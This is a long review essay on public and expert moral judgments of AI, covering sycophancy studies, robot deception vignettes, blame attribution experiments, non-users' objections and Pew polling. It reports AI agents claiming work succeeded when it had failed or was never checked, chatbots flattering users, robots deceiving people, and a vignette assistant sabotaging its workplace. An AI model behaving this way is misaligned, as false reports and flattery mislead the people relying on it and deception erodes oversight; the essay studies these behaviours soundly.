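Users do not always separate error from lying either. Some of Banks's participants described the nonsensical trip to Hawaii as both, and people on Reddit complained of agents that reported success when they had failed. Such a report can be hard to classify. If the agent's log contains an error message, the truth was available to it, so there is some case for calling the report a lie. If the agent never ran the test, an engineer might say that it hallucinated the result. That may be right about the cause but leave out the user's complaint, which is that the agent said it had checked the work when it had not. We would not usually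 accept "I was mistaken" as an excuse from a builder who claimed to have inspected a roof he had never climbed.

### Flattery that passes for advice

Experts consider sycophancy a fault, but their definition of it has changed. Early tests checked whether a model would agree with a false claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. A chatbot can flatter users in this way even while contradicting them, for example by telling someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

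The Decoder describes one case from the study, in which someone asked whether it was all right to have left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. The most popular human answer on Reddit was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home if a park has no bins.

Across 11 models, Cheng and colleagues found that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also used 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human figure for those posts is 0% only because the researchers chose them that way. The result shows how often models disagree with a crowd, which may sometimes be harsh or mistaken. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say that they are not trying to define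 how a model should behave and that the human answers probably reflect American norms.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either approved of what they had done or agreed with the crowd's judgement. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Afterwards, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

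Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again.

The experiments don't show that the public wants flattery while experts condemn it, because participants had little chance to notice that they were being flattered. Each of them saw only one kind of reply, and those in the imagined disputes did not know that a crowd had found them in the wrong. As far as they could tell, they had received a fair opinion that happened to be favourable. In the experiment that measured whether people thought the adviser was objective, the effects were stronger among those who did. Such people might well be annoyed to learn that it had flattered them.

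A researcher could test whether people really disagree with experts by showing them both replies and the crowd's verdict, then asking which reply they would rather have had. Some would probably still choose the kinder one.

People do object to flattery when it is obvious. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company acknowledged that the update had been too flattering. Yet when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, Reddit users grieved for it.

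These reactions may have come from different people, but one person could consistently have both, because someone can miss a model's jokes and warmth without wanting it to approve of a bad plan. A company that reads the August complaints as a demand for more praise may repeat the mistake it made in April.

### Lies that people approve of

Users and researchers differ mainly over what to call outdated answers, while with flattery they differ in what they know about the reply. But people can also recognise a deception, call it one, and still think it right. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, a study led by Andres Rosero of George Mason University, asked 498 people to read one of three stories about a robot. Scimex's *Is it ok for robots to lie?* summarises the stories. In one, the robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her late husband will be home soon. In another,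 it hides that it has a camera. In the third, it gets out of work by pretending to feel pain.

People recognised all three as deceptive, but on average they approved only of the lie to the woman with Alzheimer's. According to Cyprus Mail's *if robots could lie would we be okay with it* (2024), 58% thought that lie was justified. The disagreement here is about which deceptions are wrong. A strict rule against deceiving users, of the kind AI companies publish for their models, would forbid a lie that more than half of these participants thought justified. But a large minority of participants did not think it justified, and some researchers have studied robots that deceive people for their own good in health care and education, so the disagreement is not simply between experts and the public.

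The hidden camera is an example of hiding an ability, which participants found the most deceptive of the three behaviours and approved of least, according to the abstract quoted in Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*. Yet the robot could hide the camera without saying anything false, and on the three-part account it would not be lying. Much of the expert work on deception in language models looks for false statements, such as a misleading message in a game. Tests for such statements would miss a device that doesn't disclose its camera.

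Researchers also disagree about whether a robot deceives people when it shows feelings it does not have. Some think this leaves people open to manipulation. Others see no deception as long as the robot shows feelings in fitting situations and its design gives people a fair idea of what it can do. The participants who read about the robot that pretended to be in pain sided with the first group, as did the people Banks interviewed who objected to an AI claiming to understand a bad day. But the robot in the story also got out of its work, and some participants may have disapproved of that more than of the pretence.

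The approval of the comforting lie gives some reason to expect a real disagreement about flattery too. A man who has just lost his job may ask a chatbot whether it was his fault, hoping to hear that it wasn't. By Cheng and colleagues' measure, a model that gives this answer more often than people would is sycophantic. Someone who thinks the robot was right to comfort the woman with Alzheimer's might call the answer kind, at least in the short term, and object only if the man then made the same mistake in his next job.

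## Do people judge and blame an AI as they would a person?

Suppose a letting agency refuses viewings to everyone with a foreign surname. In one version, an employee called Martin reads the applications, and in the other an AI system does. People who hear about this can make three separate judgments: whether the refusals are wrong, how much Martin or the AI is to blame, and what sort of character he or it has. For example, they might judge from the refusals that Martin or the AI shouldn't handle the deposits either.

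In several experiments comparing humans with AI, people thought an act was nearly as wrong when an AI committed it as when a human did, but they blamed the AI much less.

### The same wrong by a human and a machine

Maninger and Shank took short scenarios in which a person violates one moral foundation and replaced the person with a robot, a program or another machine. For their second study, they wrote a closely matched human version of each machine scenario. In one pair, a weight-loss kiosk or the worker who runs it comments on how fat a woman looks in her jeans. Each of the 281 participants was randomly assigned to the human or the machine versions and judged six scenarios.

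| Judgment | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| Blame for the actor (1–5) | 3.88 | 2.34 |
| Actor's ability to change the outcome (1–4) | 3.60 | 2.01 |
| Judgments that the act was intentional | 82% | 44% |

The gap in blame is about ten times the gap in wrongness. Maninger and Shank explain this with a theory of blame by Bertram Malle and colleagues. In that theory, people who think someone caused a wrong first ask whether the person meant to. If so, they ask whether the person had a good reason. If not, they ask whether the person should have prevented it, and then whether the person could have. Martin might escape blame at the last step if the agency's computer had hidden the applications from him.

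When Maninger and Shank took the answers to these questions into account, they found only a small difference between the blame given to humans and to machines. For unfair acts, people blamed machines slightly more than humans who seemed equally able and equally intent on the act. So people may apply much the same standard to both, but believe that machines seldom intend anything and rarely have a choice. It's also possible that people first decide it's silly to blame a kiosk, and then say that it had no choice.

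Differences between the human and machine scripts probably contributed to the gap too. In one scenario, a human referee "intentionally" makes bad calls to help a favoured team, but the robot version omits "intentionally". In the scenarios about defying authority, the human turns away from a boss and the machine from a user. People called the machine's defiance "not morally wrong" in 39% of cases, compared with 18% for the human, perhaps partly because a user has less authority than a boss.

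Maninger and Shank conclude that people blame a machine that directly harms someone about as much as they would blame a human. That comparison adjusts for perceived intention and ability, so a person who thinks a kiosk couldn't have done otherwise may still blame it less than they would blame a human worker.

Wilson and colleagues took wrongs that people said they had seen AI systems commit and wrote nearly identical versions with human culprits. Participants rated the humans' acts as more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy than the AI systems' acts. In a second study, some participants also read the matching scenario, so those judging an AI saw a human do the same thing. This made no significant difference, so it is less likely that people judge AI more leniently simply because they haven't thought of the human case.

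Banks had earlier compared a human and a robot, both called Ray. In an online survey, 402 people watched videos of Ray answering moral dilemmas, and in a smaller laboratory study, 92 people put the dilemmas to Ray in person. Ray's answers either all upheld moral norms or all violated them. People mostly rated the bad answers as equally bad whether the human or the robot gave them. Syracuse University quotes Banks's summary that "bad behavior is bad behavior", and that machines get less credit for behaving morally and more blame when they don't.

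The claim about blame has weaker support. In the online survey, people held the human and the robot almost equally responsible. In the laboratory, the robot was too large to move between sessions, so early participants all met the robot and later ones all met the human. The two groups may therefore have differed in other ways. Banks based the idea that machines bear a heavier burden largely on correlations between the ratings. People trusted a badly behaved robot less, usually regardless of how responsible they thought it was, which is closer to a judgment of character than to blame.

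### Why some studies find more blame for machines

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reviews conflicting findings on whether people blame machines more than humans. In one experiment, 248 people read about car accidents and consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, especially when the victim died. In another, 513 people read about a decision by a human, an AI or a corporation that put others at risk, and they blamed the AI least when harm followed. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes one such decision, to use a fertiliser that polluted the groundwater.

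Studies disagree partly because they ask different questions. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants rated the same decision as less moral when an AI made it (an average of 53) than when a human did (62). But their ratings of how wrong or how permissible it was did not differ reliably. A researcher who asked only how moral the decision was would have reported that people judge AI more harshly. Perhaps people hesitate to call a program "moral" even when they see nothing wrong with what it chose.

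Combined measures can hide the same distinction. Ladak and colleagues asked 975 people how wrong it would be for each of 26 entities to harm someone, and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. They averaged the two answers into one score. A self-driving Tesla scored highest of the 14 AI systems, about the same as a chimpanzee. The score alone doesn't show whether people thought the car was especially blameworthy or thought harm by a car was especially wrong.

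Differences in measurement can't fully explain the differing results, because the car and fertiliser studies both measured blame. The studies also differ in the machine, what it did and who else people could hold responsible. People may expect a car to brake for a pedestrian but not a program to care about groundwater. They may also use "the car" as shorthand for its manufacturer, whereas the fertiliser study included a corporation as a separate case.

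A small change in how the assistant is described can reverse the result. Manoli and colleagues ran two experiments in which an assistant deliberately downloads malicious software at work to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Both experiments asked people how likely the assistant was to behave immorally. In the first, people judged a "chatbot assistant" more harshly than a "personal assistant". In the second, the researchers named the assistant Ezal and described it simply as an AI or a human, and people judged the AI less harshly than the human.

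Researchers can explain why people judge an AI's action to be as wrong as a person's yet blame the AI less, by treating wrongness and blame as separate questions. But they can't yet predict which machines people will blame more than a human. For the letting agency, the answer may depend on whether people see its software as a tool that sorts names or as something that makes judgements about them.

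### Less outrage at discrimination

Anger is different from judgments of wrongness or blame. Bigman and colleagues (2023) found that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. Maninger and Shank, citing an earlier version of this research, explain that people hesitate to attribute prejudice to a machine. Someone who hears about the letting agency may suspect Martin, but probably not the software, of disliking foreigners.

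The applicants lose the flat whether an employee or a program rejects them. The program may also have learned the pattern from years of decisions by prejudiced employees, in which case those employees had the motive that people look for. An agency could escape some of the public's anger by handing the same decisions to a program.

People who are less outraged may still disapprove. Maninger and Shank's participants rated unfairness as the worst of the machines' violations, at 3.94 out of 5, and no less wrong than unfairness by humans. But the scenarios involved acts such as bribery and biased refereeing, so the study doesn't test discrimination directly. A survey could ask the same people how angry they are about the letting agency and also whether it should have to stop, which matters more to a regulator.

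### How much of a mind people see

If people blame AI less because it seems unable to intend anything, they should blame an AI more when it seems to have more of a mind. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* summarises an early test by Shank and DeSanti, who asked people about seven real events, such as a passport-photo system that registered Asian applicants' open eyes as closed. People who were given information about the system's algorithm saw more of a mind in it, which led them to see its act as more intentional and more wrong. This is a problem for experts who recommend explaining AI systems to the public, because an explanation may also make the system seem more to blame.

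Minjoo Joo of Sookmyung Women's University in Seoul also used real events, including racist automatic labelling of photographs. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024) reports that some participants read a description giving the AI a name, age, height and hobby. People blamed an AI considerably more when they thought it had a more humanlike mind.

Whether this reduced the company's blame depended on how Joo asked. Participants gave the company less blame when they had to divide it between the AI, the programmer, the company and the government, but as much as before when they rated each one separately. Dividing blame forces a trade-off. If a participant has 100 points and raises the AI's share from 10 to 30, the other three must lose 20 between them, even if the participant is just as angry with the company. Joo warns that companies could use AI as a scapegoat, but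 the separate ratings give little support for that warning.

Perceived mind can't be the whole explanation either. Ladak and colleagues' participants rated Cicero, an AI that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, highest of the 14 AI systems on planning and self-control but relatively low on moral responsibility. The Tesla scored higher on responsibility, perhaps because a car, unlike a board-game player, can kill someone.

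People may also see less of a mind in an AI that behaves badly. In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020), a set of three experiments, participants credited robots that harmed people with less of a humanlike mind. Customers might therefore stop seeing a chatbot as a person after it insults them, even if the company has given it a name and a hobby.

### Does humanlike wording shift the blame?

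Companies often describe AI systems as if they were people, with verbs such as "understand" and "decide". *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* reports that describing AI systems as agents made people hold the companies that create them less responsible for the systems' mistakes. This happened even among people with more experience of AI, although the wording made only less experienced people see the systems as more humanlike. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* found that people gave an AI more responsibility for a work of art when the researchers described the AI as an artist rather than as an artist's tool.

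In a 2026 experiment with 815 people in the United States, describing AI in humanlike terms made little difference to how responsible participants thought AI systems, developers or users were. Participants read realistic passages about language models or recommendation systems, with or without humanlike wording, and answered the same questions before and afterwards. Another group read a text about the dangers of AI and became more worried about its effect on society and less confident in safety testing, so the method could detect changes of opinion.

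These results may be compatible, because the first study concerned responsibility for mistakes, while the 2026 experiment examined broader opinions about AI. Someone who has just read that "the AI decided" to reject a tenant might blame the agency a little less for that rejection without changing their mind about who should be responsible for AI in general.

OwnYourAI's *Lexical Anthropomorphization Influences on Moral Judgments of AI Bad Behavior*, a consultancy's summary of four experiments with 1,020 people, deals more directly with specific wrongs. It also reports that humanlike language had "limited" influence on people's judgments of bad behaviour, except that people who had read more humanlike descriptions thought the AI more capable of dishonesty. This fits the idea that lying, unlike giving a useless answer, requires a mind. The summary gives no effect sizes, so "limited" could mean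 almost no influence or a modest amount.

In the same experiments, the type of wrong mattered more than how the AI was described. When the AI harmed someone or behaved in a degrading way, participants formed the broadest negative view of its character and thought it capable of other wrongs they hadn't seen. Some participants who had first seen the AI described in humanlike terms went back to calling it a mere program after it misbehaved, and then judged it less severely. This resembles the loss of perceived mind reported in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*.

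Researchers sometimes conflate the effects of how an AI is described with the effects of using AI at all. Petersen argues in *The Effects of Anthropomorphic Linguistic Framing on the Online Sentence Processing* that humanlike language can make readers less outraged when an AI discriminates, citing Bigman and colleagues. But if people are less outraged because they see no prejudice in a machine, wording that makes it seem more like a person should make them more outraged at it. They could still be less outraged at the company, so a study of wording needs to ask about the AI and the company separately.

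### When one AI's misconduct counts against others

In the first of the experiments with the sabotaging assistant, Manoli and colleagues had 727 people read either about the sabotage or about an ordinary day at work. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and others of its kind, would be to do various good and bad things, such as breaking the law after being told not to. Those who read about the sabotage expected worse behaviour from both the assistant and others of its kind, to about the same extent whether the assistant was a human or a chatbot.

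The second experiment, with 684 people, used much wider groups. Reading about Ezal the AI made people think worse of AI systems in general, but reading about Ezal the human did not make them think worse of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. They also cite 13 experiments on government welfare programmes, with more than 3,000 participants in total. In those experiments, one AI's failure damaged opinions of other AI systems more than one official's failure damaged opinions of other people.

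The comparison is somewhat uneven because everyone in the study had met thousands of people, while most had far less experience of AI. A story about a single saboteur could hardly change their view of humanity, but might more easily change their view of AI.

Generalising about AI can also be reasonable. A fault in the agency's software probably affects every branch that uses it, whereas Martin's prejudice is little evidence about his colleague at the next desk. Products from different companies may even run on the same underlying model. Distrusting a translation program because a chatbot sabotaged an office makes less sense. A developer whose system has done nothing wrong could still lose customers because another developer's system misbehaved.

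### The wish to punish

People often want to punish those they blame, but researchers know less about what people want to happen to an AI than about how much they blame it. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) treats the public desire to punish AI as a set of open questions. Ladak and colleagues cite research in which people attributed more abilities, such as thought and language, to more humanlike robots and were then more willing to punish them.

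It isn't obvious what punishing an AI would involve. If it means making the culprit suffer, few people can think it would work on a chatbot, since Ladak and colleagues' participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. People who say an AI deserves punishment may want it switched off so that it can't repeat what it did, an official acknowledgement that it did wrong, or a penalty for the company.

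A survey could separate these wishes by telling participants that the letting agency has already replaced the software and compensated every applicant. If participants still wanted something done to the old program, their wish would concern the program itself. If not, a question about punishing AI would mostly have measured their wish to have the problem fixed and the applicants compensated. Switching off a popular system would also affect people who did nothing wrong, including users who are attached to it, as some were to GPT-4o.

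### Where the public agrees with experts

Experts usually place responsibility on the organisations that build or use an AI system. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues assigned most of it to developers and governments, and the tribunal in the Air Canada case held the airline liable for its chatbot's reply. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that humanlike language in policy can draw attention away from developers, deployers and institutions.

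The public largely agrees that organisations carry more of the blame. Research cited by Manoli and colleagues found that people blame service robots for mistakes less than they blame the firms that deploy them. Ladak and colleagues' participants rated a corporation as more morally responsible than any of the 14 AI systems. In seven other experiments, with 2,499 people, participants were more likely to say that a created agent belonged to its inventor when it had done harm than when it had done good. This may have been their way of holding the inventor responsible.

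Interviewees and experts seem to disagree more about users. Banks's interviewees faulted users more often than anyone else except the AI, while Saeri and colleagues' experts gave users only minimal or moderate responsibility. But the experts were asked who should deal with a risk in future, and the interviewees were reacting to something that had already gone wrong, so the same person could hold both views. For example, a tenant can think that applicants should have complained sooner and still expect the agency to check its software.

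People also put some of the blame on the AI itself, which experts don't usually need to do to assign responsibility. Maninger and Shank suggest this could shield a manufacturer from scrutiny, though Joo's separate ratings suggest it doesn't have to. The danger is greater when somebody has to divide a fixed sum. If a court assigned a third of the blame to the letting agency's software, the software couldn't pay a third of the compensation, so the applicants would go short unless the agency or the developer paid it.

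## Do people who do not use chatbots judge AI differently?

Someone who has never used a chatbot may still be denied a job interview by an AI system or live next to an AI data centre. According to Gallup, seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data centre in their area. But non-users are easy to miss in the evidence because they don't write Replika reviews or Reddit posts about runaway agents, and they don't appear in companies' usage data.

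Few studies report the views of non-users separately. Banks's 28 interviewees included some non-users, but the sample is too small to compare them with users. Most other researchers compare people who use AI a lot with people who use it less, or opponents of AI with everyone else.

Surveys define non-users differently. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, in which 72% had used at least one major AI tool and 28% had not. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks about use in the last three months, according to Our World in Data. By Eurostat's measure, someone who tried ChatGPT in January, disliked it and stopped is a non-user by June, even though they judge it from experience.

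### Reasons for staying away

In 2025, 64% of non-users in the EU said they had no need for generative AI, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals*. Another 14% didn't know how to use it, 9% hadn't heard of it, and 7% had concerns about privacy and security. These figures don't show how many non-users object on moral grounds, because the survey didn't offer that answer. Eurostat's *Individuals*, the dataset on reasons for non-use, has codes only for those four reasons and "other". A person who thinks AI art is theft could truthfully choose either "other" or "no need".

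The results also depend on how many reasons people can give. The EU figures add up to 94%, which suggests that each person gave one main reason. People could evidently give several in the figures from Spain's statistics office, INE, where 67.1% had no need for generative AI, 43.8% were concerned about privacy, security or protection, and 27.8% had other reasons.

Gallup's survey of American workers included ethical opposition as a possible reason for not using AI. Among workers who never used the AI their employers made available, 43% said they were ethically opposed to it, nearly as many as the 46% who preferred to keep working as they did. These workers could have used AI but didn't, so they probably include a larger share of committed objectors than non-users in general. They could also be ethically opposed for many reasons, such as the electricity AI uses or the jobs it replaces.

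Some people avoid AI because they have had bad experiences with it. Fortune (2026), reporting on the Gallup findings, describes a lawyer who tried AI for legal research and found that it made things up, even when the tool was custom-built for legal work. People who use AI also complain that it makes things up.

### Opposition that better results would not change

A person who says that AI companions are wrong may mean that they have bad effects, or that they would be wrong whatever their effects. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these views in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper with four studies. They first analysed US news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that moral language about AI was roughly as common as moral language about vaccines and genetically modified organisms.

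They then surveyed three representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed AI outright. The researchers looked for three signs that this opposition was a moral conviction. Someone who opposes AI companions, for example, is insensitive to consequences if she would object however large the benefits and small the risks. She is insensitive to quantity if she thinks a few AI companions are as wrong as a million. She is a universalist if she thinks they would be wrong even in a country where everybody accepted them. Most opponents showed these signs.

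This is a majority of the people who oppose a use, and they are a minority of the public. If 6% of people oppose a use and just over half of them do so on principle, those objectors make up about 3% of the public. If 44% oppose it, the figure is at least 22%. In an earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for AI art, companionship and legal AI, but not for the fourth use in the survey.

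People who say that no benefit would change their minds may also doubt the premise of the question. Someone asked to imagine a safe and useful AI lawyer, for example, may answer about the AI lawyers she expects to get. Opponents with moral convictions typically gave practical reasons for their views. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues think practical arguments alone may not persuade such people, but some of these opponents may have been sincere about their practical reasons.

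The researchers also found that a single general attitude best explained people's views of the different uses. People who objected to AI art, for example, also tended to object to legal AI. This fits a general moral objection to AI, but distrust of technology companies could produce the same pattern.

People with stronger moral objections also used AI less. The researchers invited participants back 75 and 573 days after the earlier surveys and gave them a task in which using AI would benefit them. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42% less. The surveys came first, so refusing AI in the task can't have caused the objections. But some participants may already have been avoiding AI when they took the survey, and may have come to disapprove of it because they didn't want to use it.

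In the announcement of Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), Michael Inzlicht, one of the researchers, describes this opposition as a conviction that using AI is wrong, "full stop". He argues that it makes people ignore evidence and treat an empirical question as settled. That criticism is fair when someone refuses to look at a chatbot's error rate, but less fair when someone accepts every study of parole software's accuracy and still thinks, for reasons other than accuracy, that a person should make the decision. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that rejecting AI on principle could be reasonable, but asks whether it is.

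### What makes a use unacceptable

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 things people might do with AI or to it. Each participant saw 12 and ticked any of five qualities that applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable each was, from 1 to 7.

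The share of people who ticked each quality predicted the average ratings very well. When the researchers predicted each item from the other 99, the five qualities accounted for 91.4% of the variation. Risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6%. For the 40 personal uses, the formula was:

Acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risk + 2.72 × benefit − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 0.11 × reduced accountability

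Of the people who judged a romantic relationship with an AI robot, 42% called it risky, 11% beneficial, 26% dishonest and 97% unnatural, and 12% thought it reduced accountability. From these shares, entered as 0.42, 0.11 and so on, the formula predicts an average rating of 1.9, almost exactly the actual 1.89. If nobody had seen any risk, the prediction would rise only to 2.3, still well below the neutral rating of 4, so making the robot safer would do little to make the relationship acceptable.

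But people may call a use "unnatural" partly because they disapprove of it. To allow for this, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the ticks of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The qualities then accounted for 46.6% of the variation, which is still a lot, but the drop suggests that people's verdicts influenced some of their ticks.

In *Why (not) use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked each of 197 participants about either five AI systems that would do a human job or five that would help with personal health. Participants said whether each system should exist and whether they would use it, and explained in their own words why and what would change their minds. The researchers used a language model to sort the reasons into two main types. Cost-benefit reasons concern results, such as giving more people access to medical advice. Rule-based reasons concern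 whether the act itself is right or wrong, as when one participant wrote that AI trying to sell you things "is immoral".

The first two columns of figures below convert the average scores for the five jobs into percentages.

| AI doing the job of | Should be developed | Would use it | Gave only rule-based reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% | 8% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% | 11% |
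| Interviewer for government benefits | 58% | 61% | 20% |
| Lawyer | 52% | 56% | 22% |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% | 30% |

Rule-based reasons became more common as support fell. But of the 100 people who considered the AI teacher, 62 opposed it and 64 gave only cost-benefit reasons, so at least 26 opponents gave only cost-benefit reasons. Support was higher for the health systems, ranging from 67% for medical advice before a consultation to 93% for personalised meal tips.

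Only 7% of the answers about what would change people's minds said that nothing would. Participants opposed development in about 29% of their judgments, so even if every "nothing" answer came from an opponent, about three quarters of the objections were conditional. This seems to contradict the finding that most opponents would not change their minds.

The questions differed, however. Mun and colleagues asked people to complete a sentence such as "Lawyer AI should be developed if...", which invites a condition. Some of the conditions changed the AI's use, not just its results. One participant would accept the benefits interviewer if it only read and screened applications and left the decisions to people. Someone who believes on principle that no machine should decide who gets benefits could give the same answer.

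### When the use itself is the wrong

Some people object to the use of AI itself, and *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) offers an explanation. Conscience guides people's decisions, but it also makes them spend time on those with moral weight. A parole officer may lie awake over a case, while a program feels no such pressure, so giving it the decision can seem like cheating. This objection would still apply even if the program made fewer mistakes than the officer.

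People may also disapprove of whoever uses the AI. In *A Costly Co-Pilot?*, which covers four studies with 1,219 people in three countries, participants thought less of the moral character of people who did a task with AI than of people who did it without. According to the paper's title, the reason is how much effort people seem to have made. If so, people could think less of a student for handing in a chatbot's essay even if the essay was perfect.

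People who use AI also raise objections of this kind. In the Rutgers survey, between 45% and 54% of adults, depending on the decision, said that AI should not be used at all in hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Only 28% had never used a major AI tool, so even if all of them objected to a given use, at least 17% of all adults had used one and still objected.

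This complaint doesn't fit in a list of bad behaviours, because the system may have done nothing wrong. The closest entries in the MIT list are "devalued human work" and "loss of human agency", but these describe harms that a use of AI might cause. A developer can't resolve the objection by improving the product, though an employer or a court can do so by leaving the decision to a person.

### Would familiarity change their minds?

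People may disapprove of AI because they are unfamiliar with it. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were more accepting of it, but the correlation was a modest 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the differences in acceptance between people. Experience of a particular personal use was more strongly correlated with acceptance of that use, typically at 0.34. Mun and colleagues also found more acceptance among people who often used generative AI.

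People also avoid AI uses they disapprove of, so disapproval could explain their lack of experience. But Eriksson and colleagues point out that experience and acceptance are also linked for organisational uses, such as AI in customer service, which people often encounter without choosing to. The typical correlation for these uses was 0.21, which gives some support to the idea that experience makes people more accepting. The five qualities accounted for about 44% of the link between experience and acceptance, since people with experience of a use tended to see more benefit in it and less risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness.

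But becoming familiar with AI can mean learning about its faults. In Mun and colleagues' survey, people who knew more about AI ethics were less accepting of AI, although frequent users were more accepting. According to Futurism, a study in the Journal of Marketing found that AI's biggest fans tend to understand it least. Using AI may not teach people much about it. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults, but daily users averaged 49% correct on a test of 12 statements, compared with 48% for all adults. Daily users were also nearly as likely to be worried about AI (48%) as adults in general (50%).

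Public opinion has not warmed as AI has spread. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 70% of Americans now consider themselves knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% over the past year, but it had been 40% in 2023, so opinion has not worsened steadily. Among adults under 30, the share reached 47%, up from 27% in 2024. National averages can't show whether the same people learned more and liked AI less, but they make it doubtful that opposition will fade simply because people get used to AI.

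An experiment could help show whether using a chatbot changes how people judge AI. Researchers could give a chatbot to a random half of a group of non-users for three months, then ask the whole group about its errors and its use in parole decisions. Experience might easily make people judge the errors less harshly without changing their view of its use in parole decisions.

### Gender, religion and politics

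In Mun and colleagues' survey, participants who weren't men were about 15 percentage points less likely than men to support an AI system, after accounting for other traits. The gap was about 24 points for systems that would replace a worker. People who often experienced discrimination were also less willing to see those systems developed. The sample is small, but an average across the whole public could hide opposition among the people who expect to lose most.

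*God or the Machine* (2026) links stronger religiosity to more negative attitudes to AI, possibly because of an aversion to "playing God". Like the complaint that a use of AI is unnatural, that objection is hard to answer with evidence that the system works.

Political differences seem less stable. Strongly liberal participants in Mun and colleagues' survey were less willing than moderates to use the systems. But in late 2024, Rutgers found that Democrats were more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest, by 56% to 45%. By August 2026 the positions had reversed, to 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. A reversal within two years suggests that people were responding partly to events or their party's leaders, not just to lasting moral values. Majorities of both parties (62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans) still wanted strict regulation of AI.

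## How far apart are the public and experts when asked the same questions?

When pollsters ask both groups the same questions, AI experts are much more hopeful than the public about how AI will affect work, the country and their own lives. But both groups are similarly worried about false information, biased decisions and weak regulation. The size of the gap therefore depends on the question, and may also depend on what each group understands by "risk", a subject psychologists studied long before chatbots.

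### What counts as a risk

In the psychometric approach to risk, people rate many hazards on the same scales, such as how risky each hazard is, how well they can control it and how new it seems. Researchers then look for patterns in the ratings. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that regulators need such research, because well-intended policies may fail if nobody understands how people think about risk.

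In an early study comparing expert and public views of risk, experts ranked nuclear power 20th out of 30 activities and technologies, while members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked it first. The experts' ratings closely followed estimates of how many people each hazard killed in a year. Lay people could also estimate those deaths reasonably well, but their risk ratings depended more on other factors such as dread, lack of control and the potential for catastrophe.

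Experts and lay people can therefore disagree about risk while agreeing on the facts. Two neighbours might both believe that a chemical plant will almost certainly kill nobody this year but has a very small chance of killing 5,000 people. If one calls the plant safe and the other calls it a serious risk, better figures won't settle the argument.

Experts are sometimes more worried about a risk than the public is. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency in which experts ranked indoor radon, a radioactive gas, and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. In polls from about the same time, the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower, and ranked chemical waste and water pollution highest. Perhaps people minded chemical waste more because a company had dumped it, whereas radon seeps into houses naturally.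 But the experts and the public answered different surveys, so the wording may have contributed to the difference.

### Where Americans and experts part

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, avoided that problem in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by asking both groups many of the same questions. They surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024, weighting the answers to represent the population, and 1,013 experts between August and October that year. The experts had written papers for, or spoken at, AI conferences. In the table, "highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

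| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years | 23% | 73% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
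| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |
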